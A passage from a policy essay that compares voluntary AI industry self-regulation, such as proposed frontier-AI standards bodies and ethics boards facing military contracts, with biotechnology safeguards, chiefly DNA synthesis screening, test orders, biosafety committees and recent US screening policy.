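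| Measurable performance | Public emissions data | Detailed inspections, kept secret | No settled tests, and military use is often classified |
| Sanctions | Expulsion, unused in the programme's first decade | Peer pressure and insurance | Mainly bad publicity |
| Regulator behind the scheme | Yes, but many emissions are lawful | Can close a plant | No American agency licenses advanced models |

AI companies share an interest in preventing a disaster, because one caused by any company's model would probably bring regulation on all of them. A disputed military contract is different because rivals can gain from it, as Palantir did when Google left Project Maven. Likewise, customers who gave up ChatGPT over OpenAI's Pentagon deal could switch to another company's model.

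Measurement is harder for AI than for chemicals because AI has no equivalent of a physical quantity such as pounds of arsenic. Ratings of AI companies' promises have mostly relied on documents that the companies publish. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, point out that there is no settled science for assessing the most advanced models, and that models change between tests. Outside testers see only what a company chooses to show them, usually under a non-disclosure agreement.

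Nguyen and colleagues discuss the FINRA-style standards body that Hassabis proposed in July 2026. Companies would submit new models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of doing business in the United States. They would also provide most of the body's funding. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which charged the firms whose debt they rated. They want companies to commit funding and access together for several years, so that none can quietly withdraw either.

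Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight of the new body, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. By September, they intended to set it up themselves "without government oversight" and hoped to launch it by early 2027, The Information reports in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Without that oversight, the body would resemble Responsible Care more than INPO, although having skilled testers with guaranteed access would still be better than letting companies grade themselves. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, are more hopeful about voluntary schemes, which they think can draw on the companies' own expertise and resources.

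Even when companies want sanctions, competition law limits how far rivals may punish one another. King and Lenox give this as one reason why the chemical association's powers were so weak. AI companies face a similar objection. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, has accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, though Cohere has a commercial interest in saying so.

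Government backing for self-regulation could even make matters worse in military work. The NRC's power strengthened INPO's advice because the NRC wanted safer plants than some of their owners did. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on AI than Anthropic did, and used its power to punish the company for keeping its limits. A self-regulatory body that banned its members from certain military uses would also have to deal with the Pentagon as a customer.

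INPO and Responsible Care also offer little guidance on which customers to refuse. INPO inspects how companies run reactors. Responsible Care asked its members to check that their customers handled chemicals safely, but a plant's emissions record covers only the phosgene that escapes and doesn't show who buys the rest. Governments decide who may buy dangerous chemicals and nuclear materials, mainly through treaties and export licences. An AI standards body that only tested models before release would not assess their buyers either. Many companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their customers as well as their products, which is closer to what an ethics board would have to do.

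## Voluntary safeguards in biotechnology: what tests and audits found

Companies that make DNA to order can refuse customers, and outsiders can place orders to test whether they do. Researchers have done this with dozens of companies, so the evidence is unusually direct. Biotechnology also has committees that review risky laboratory experiments, but much less is known about how well they work.

### How DNA companies screen their orders

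Laboratories usually order synthetic DNA online. The supplier's software compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, an employee with scientific training examines the order, checks who the customer is and may ask what the DNA is for. The supplier then ships the order, refuses it or reports it to the authorities. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to want part of a dangerous virus, so the supplier has to judge the customer as well as the sequence.

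Private groups began working on screening after scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that by the middle of that decade they had written screening software that suppliers could use voluntarily. In an early outside test in 2006, a reporter for The Guardian ordered a segment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London flat. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a network of researchers from industry, universities and government, says in *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) that the resulting attention helped bring about lasting changes. In 2009 five large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common protocol.

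Under the protocol, members compare the complete sequence of every gene order with a database of regulated pathogens, as Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* explains. They also check customers, keep records and alert the authorities to suspicious orders. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* describes this as self-regulation by an industry that had no government guidance of its own. The first US guidance came in 2010.

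GEN, a biotechnology news magazine, reported at the time that the consortium's five founders made 80 percent of all synthesized genes. The figure is old and came with the founders' own announcement, but it is often used to suggest that the consortium covers most of the market. Dozens of other suppliers have since remained outside the consortium, and laboratories can now buy benchtop machines that print DNA on site.

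A careful DNA supplier has higher costs than a careless one because it pays for screening software and for experts to review matches. It may also lose customers who dislike answering questions. *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, points out that screening takes up a growing share of the cost as DNA gets cheaper. For example, if screening adds $5 to an order, the careful supplier has a 5 percent disadvantage on a $100 order, but a 20 percent disadvantage if the price falls to $25. The customer gets the same DNA either way, so the careless supplier can charge less while still benefiting from the industry's good reputation.

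### The orders placed with 38 suppliers

In October 2023, two graduate students in Kevin Esvelt's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested the industry's safeguards by placing real orders with 38 suppliers. The FBI oversaw the work, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024). Of the 38 suppliers, 36 shipped DNA that should have led them to refuse or ask more questions. The University of Nebraska Medical Center reported when the results came out in 2024 that the team had received all the genetic material needed to recreate the 1918 influenza virus.

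Many of the suppliers had screening systems. In *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments*, Esvelt stresses that his lab managed to buy fragments even from companies that check orders for hazardous sequences. A survey asking the same companies whether they screened orders would have been much more reassuring.

The test produced 36 failures out of 38, far too many to blame on a few careless employees. It does not show that almost anybody could have made the virus, because turning DNA into a working virus takes skill and a laboratory, and the students never tried. It was also a single round of orders, so it cannot show how the same suppliers perform today.

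It is harder to find out whether DNA suppliers have fixed their screening than to show that it failed, because each supplier runs its own checks and has reasons not to publicise changes to them. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) planned a broader series of test orders for 2024 and 2025, covering how suppliers screen customers and sequences and follow up on warnings (*End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*). In the United States, a federal agency is now supposed to take over regular testing.

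### Microsoft's test of the software

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a second test of the screening software, in which researchers ordered no DNA. The team, led by Microsoft, used AI to design more than 70,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening programs. The programs missed thousands of the sequences.

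This time the researchers worked with the software's developers on updates, which the developers distributed before the study appeared in Science. GlobalSpec reported that the updated tools caught 97 percent of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial. Nobody had made the proteins, so it is uncertain how many of the variants would have been harmful.

Some of the study's authors worked for companies that sell synthetic DNA or screening software. This makes the study less independent than the MIT test but probably also explains the quick repair, since the people who found the fault could fix it. A buyer of DNA still has to trust that the supplier installed the update, acts on the software's warnings and checks its customers, and only a test order can examine all three together.

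Both teams had to decide how much to publish. Microsoft's researchers placed their sensitive data with a non-profit that vets people who ask for access, so other specialists can check the work without the gaps in the safeguards becoming public. The arrangement is a useful precedent for a compromise with AI companies, which often argue that they cannot let outsiders examine sensitive information.

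The companies have also tried to measure their own performance. A working group of the gene synthesis consortium built a prototype set of sequences for comparing screening tools, described in *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set*. The group found accuracy hard to assess, partly because experts disagree about which sequences are risky. A test set can help developers agree, but suppliers who know its contents can prepare for it, which they cannot do for an unannounced order.

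### Asilomar and the biosafety committees

Biologists tried to regulate their own research long before they could order genes online. In 1974 a group of leading scientists asked colleagues to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February. They agreed that most of the work could resume under safety precautions matched to the risk, and that some experiments should wait. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976.

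The organisers of Asilomar left biological weapons off the agenda. The meeting dealt with accidents, which nobody there wanted, and avoided the question of what to do about people who intended harm. This is one objection to the claim, often made, that Asilomar proves scientists can govern themselves. The meeting's success is weak evidence that researchers would give up work that a government or a paying customer had asked for.

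The guidelines led to institutional biosafety committees, which review experiments with genetically modified organisms. A committee must have at least five members, including two who have no other tie to the institution. Unlike most corporate ethics boards, it can refuse to approve an experiment. But it mainly judges whether a laboratory can do the work safely, and it has no general authority over who later uses the results.

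An institution that accepts any NIH money for this kind of research must have a committee and apply the NIH guidelines to all such research, including projects funded by others. A company without NIH money has no such federal duty, though some set up committees voluntarily and a few places require them by local law. Cambridge, Massachusetts, where many biotechnology companies are based, has applied the guidelines to private laboratories since 1977. A small company can hire a firm to run its committee. The firm's reviewers are experienced, but they depend on the company for business.

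Federal policy has generally not covered privately funded research, except for work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) explains that the Federal Select Agent Program controls who may possess, use or transfer them, regardless of who funds the work.

### What the committees' records showed

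In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a small group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked several hundred biosafety committees for their meeting minutes. Many sent nothing useful, and others sent records suggesting that they rarely met. The group had strong views about the research, and a committee with poor minutes may still review experiments carefully. But outsiders could not tell whether a committee was diligent or existed in name only, just as they could not tell whether DeepMind's ethics board had ever met.

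The Sunshine Project later found a more serious failure at Texas A&M University. A laboratory worker there had caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in February 2006. The university had to report the infection to the federal government by law, but did so only in April 2007, after the group had asked for its records. The government then suspended the university's work with dangerous pathogens, and the university paid $1 million. The case shows that even a legal duty to report can fail when only the institution knows about the problem, and that a right to see records can allow a group with no power over the laboratory to expose the failure.

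In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that no agency knew how many high-containment laboratories the United States had. These records and audits are old, and they concern universities and government laboratories more than companies. Private laboratories may be better or worse, but there is little to audit because they have no duty to publish anything.

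NIH has required the committees to publish their minutes since June 2025, and in August 2026 it proposed a replacement for the guidelines. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend the committees' work to naturally occurring pathogens and other biological hazards. It would cover all such research at any institution that receives NIH money. NIH also asks how to encourage voluntary compliance at institutions that don't.

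Institutions would have to keep a current list of committee members on their websites instead of sending NIH one each year, according to the agency's comparison of the old and new rules (NIH, 2026). They would also have to get NIH to approve a written promise to comply, and renew it every four years. A standard template for minutes would make it easier to compare committees, although minutes cannot show whether members felt free to disagree with a colleague who brings in large grants. NIH took comments until 19 October and has not yet issued a final policy.

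### Review of dual-use research

Biosafety committees were set up to prevent accidents, while the review of dual-use research addresses the risk that somebody might misuse the results. The mousepox experiment had drawn attention to this risk in 2001, but US policy changed only after two laboratories made a dangerous bird flu virus more transmissible between mammals in 2011. A 2012 policy required federal agencies to review such research, and a 2014 policy required institutions with federal funding to set up their own review bodies. A broader policy replaced both in 2024.

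Privately funded research could avoid these rules. In 2017 it emerged that Canadian scientists had reconstructed horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, with funding from the American drug company Tonix. The company wanted a safer smallpox vaccine, but critics feared that the work would make smallpox itself easier to recreate. The US policy did not apply because the research was privately funded and done in Canada, and horsepox was not on the policy's list of pathogens. An internal ethics board could have considered the critics' argument before the work began, but the policy did not require Tonix to have one.

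In May 2025 President Trump ordered a stricter approach. The resulting policy was approved on 20 July 2026 and replaced the 2024 one, according to the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) from ASPR, the health department's emergency preparedness office. The policy ends federal support for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and was due to take effect in mid-November. A new government board will review proposals that may fall into that category and advise the agency considering whether to fund them, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

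The new board moves some of the review out of the institutions that stand to gain from the grants. But researchers still have to keep checking whether their own work has become dangerous, so the person who makes the first judgement is often the one with the most to lose from it. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy defines the forbidden research too broadly and will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. It would prefer more money for safe facilities and training. Supporters of binding ethics boards also have to consider that a ban can stop useful work.

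The policy still does not cover privately funded research. According to ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), an interagency group will explore "additional regulatory, legislative or other actions" that might cover it. A 2024 Senate bill would have created a Life Sciences Research Security Board, and the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* lists extending oversight to some private research as an option for lawmakers.

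### Compulsory screening and its limits

The rules for synthetic DNA have moved further. In 2024 the US government told researchers to spend federal life science funding only with suppliers that followed its screening framework, but suppliers largely vouched for themselves. On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the framework with a stricter policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, sets out the main changes:

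| | Framework of 2024 | Policy of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that a supplier screens | Mostly its own statement | Certification, with screening tools verified by a federal agency |
| Outside testing | No regular programme | The agency will test both tools and suppliers |
| Benchtop machines | Rules on their sale | New machines must refuse jobs that a verified screening tool has not authorised |
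| Penalties | Few | Loss of funding, and up to five years without eligibility for more |

The agency is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Suppliers must also verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, which gives administrators a reason to watch what their laboratories buy.

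The policy still depends on federal money, so a supplier that sells only to private customers can ignore it. A later president can also rewrite it. The Chinese report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes Drew Endy of Stanford University, who considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get enough money for its new duties. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that the rules do not cover benchtop machines already in use. She wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness because screening is only one of many defences.

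Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, could extend screening to the whole American market. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to combine them and pass the result early in the session that begins in January 2027. The British government published screening guidance in October 2024 but did not make it compulsory. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed legal duties for suppliers as part of a Biotech Act, which needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep their American customers.

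Major US synthesis companies have themselves asked for regulation, endorsing a law that would cover all their competitors. The White House policy acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete with those that skip safeguards. EBRC (2025) recommended an enforceable framework to the government, drawing on discussions with suppliers and customers. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) also supports stronger screening, noting that most screening was still voluntary and uneven that June. The same month, researchers, security experts and former White House officials signed an open letter asking for compulsory screening and record-keeping (GEN's *Open Letter* (2026)).

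The companies' support is good evidence that the price disadvantage is real, because a law would raise their rivals' costs to the level they already bear. However, Hopkins warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its own regulator. Large suppliers, for example, might favour paperwork requirements that they can easily afford but a small competitor cannot. Free or cheap screening tools would reduce that danger.

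### What a test order can establish

Outsiders can use test orders to estimate how often a supplier ships dangerous orders. A supplier that ships one in ten of the dangerous orders it receives would pass five independent tests 59 percent of the time, so passing five is weak evidence that a supplier is reliable. It would pass thirty tests only 4 percent of the time, so a supplier that passes all thirty probably ships fewer than one in ten. These estimates apply only if the test orders resemble those a dangerous customer would send, which is why experts keep changing the tests.

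In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) propose targets of this kind. Their organisation, Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA security, wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 percent to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. It also wants enough secrecy to keep criminals from working out which suppliers are weakest. The public may therefore never learn which companies are careless, which limits how far bad publicity can punish them. Somebody who sees the results needs the power to act on them, and NIST's certification could provide it.

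No outsider can run a comparable test on an ethics board that reviews a secret military contract. A researcher cannot pose as the Pentagon and offer Google a classified agreement, and there are too few such agreements to calculate a failure rate. Outsiders have to rely on leaks, former employees and whatever the company releases. A particular board may deserve their trust, but they cannot verify that before a failure occurs.

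A DNA supplier also loses little by refusing one suspicious order, because the sale is small and most of its screening costs are the same whether or not it refuses. But an AI company that turns down a military contract may lose hundreds of millions of dollars and anger a government. Even an excellent record on DNA orders would therefore be weak evidence that a voluntary safeguard could work under that kind of pressure.

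An auditor inside the company could still borrow part of the method. With the directors' permission, the auditor could slip invented proposals into the ethics board's normal work, some with a forbidden use hidden in the details, and count how many of those the members caught. This would show whether proposals reach the board and whether its members read them carefully, but not whether the chief executive would accept a refusal, because turning down an invented contract loses the company no money.
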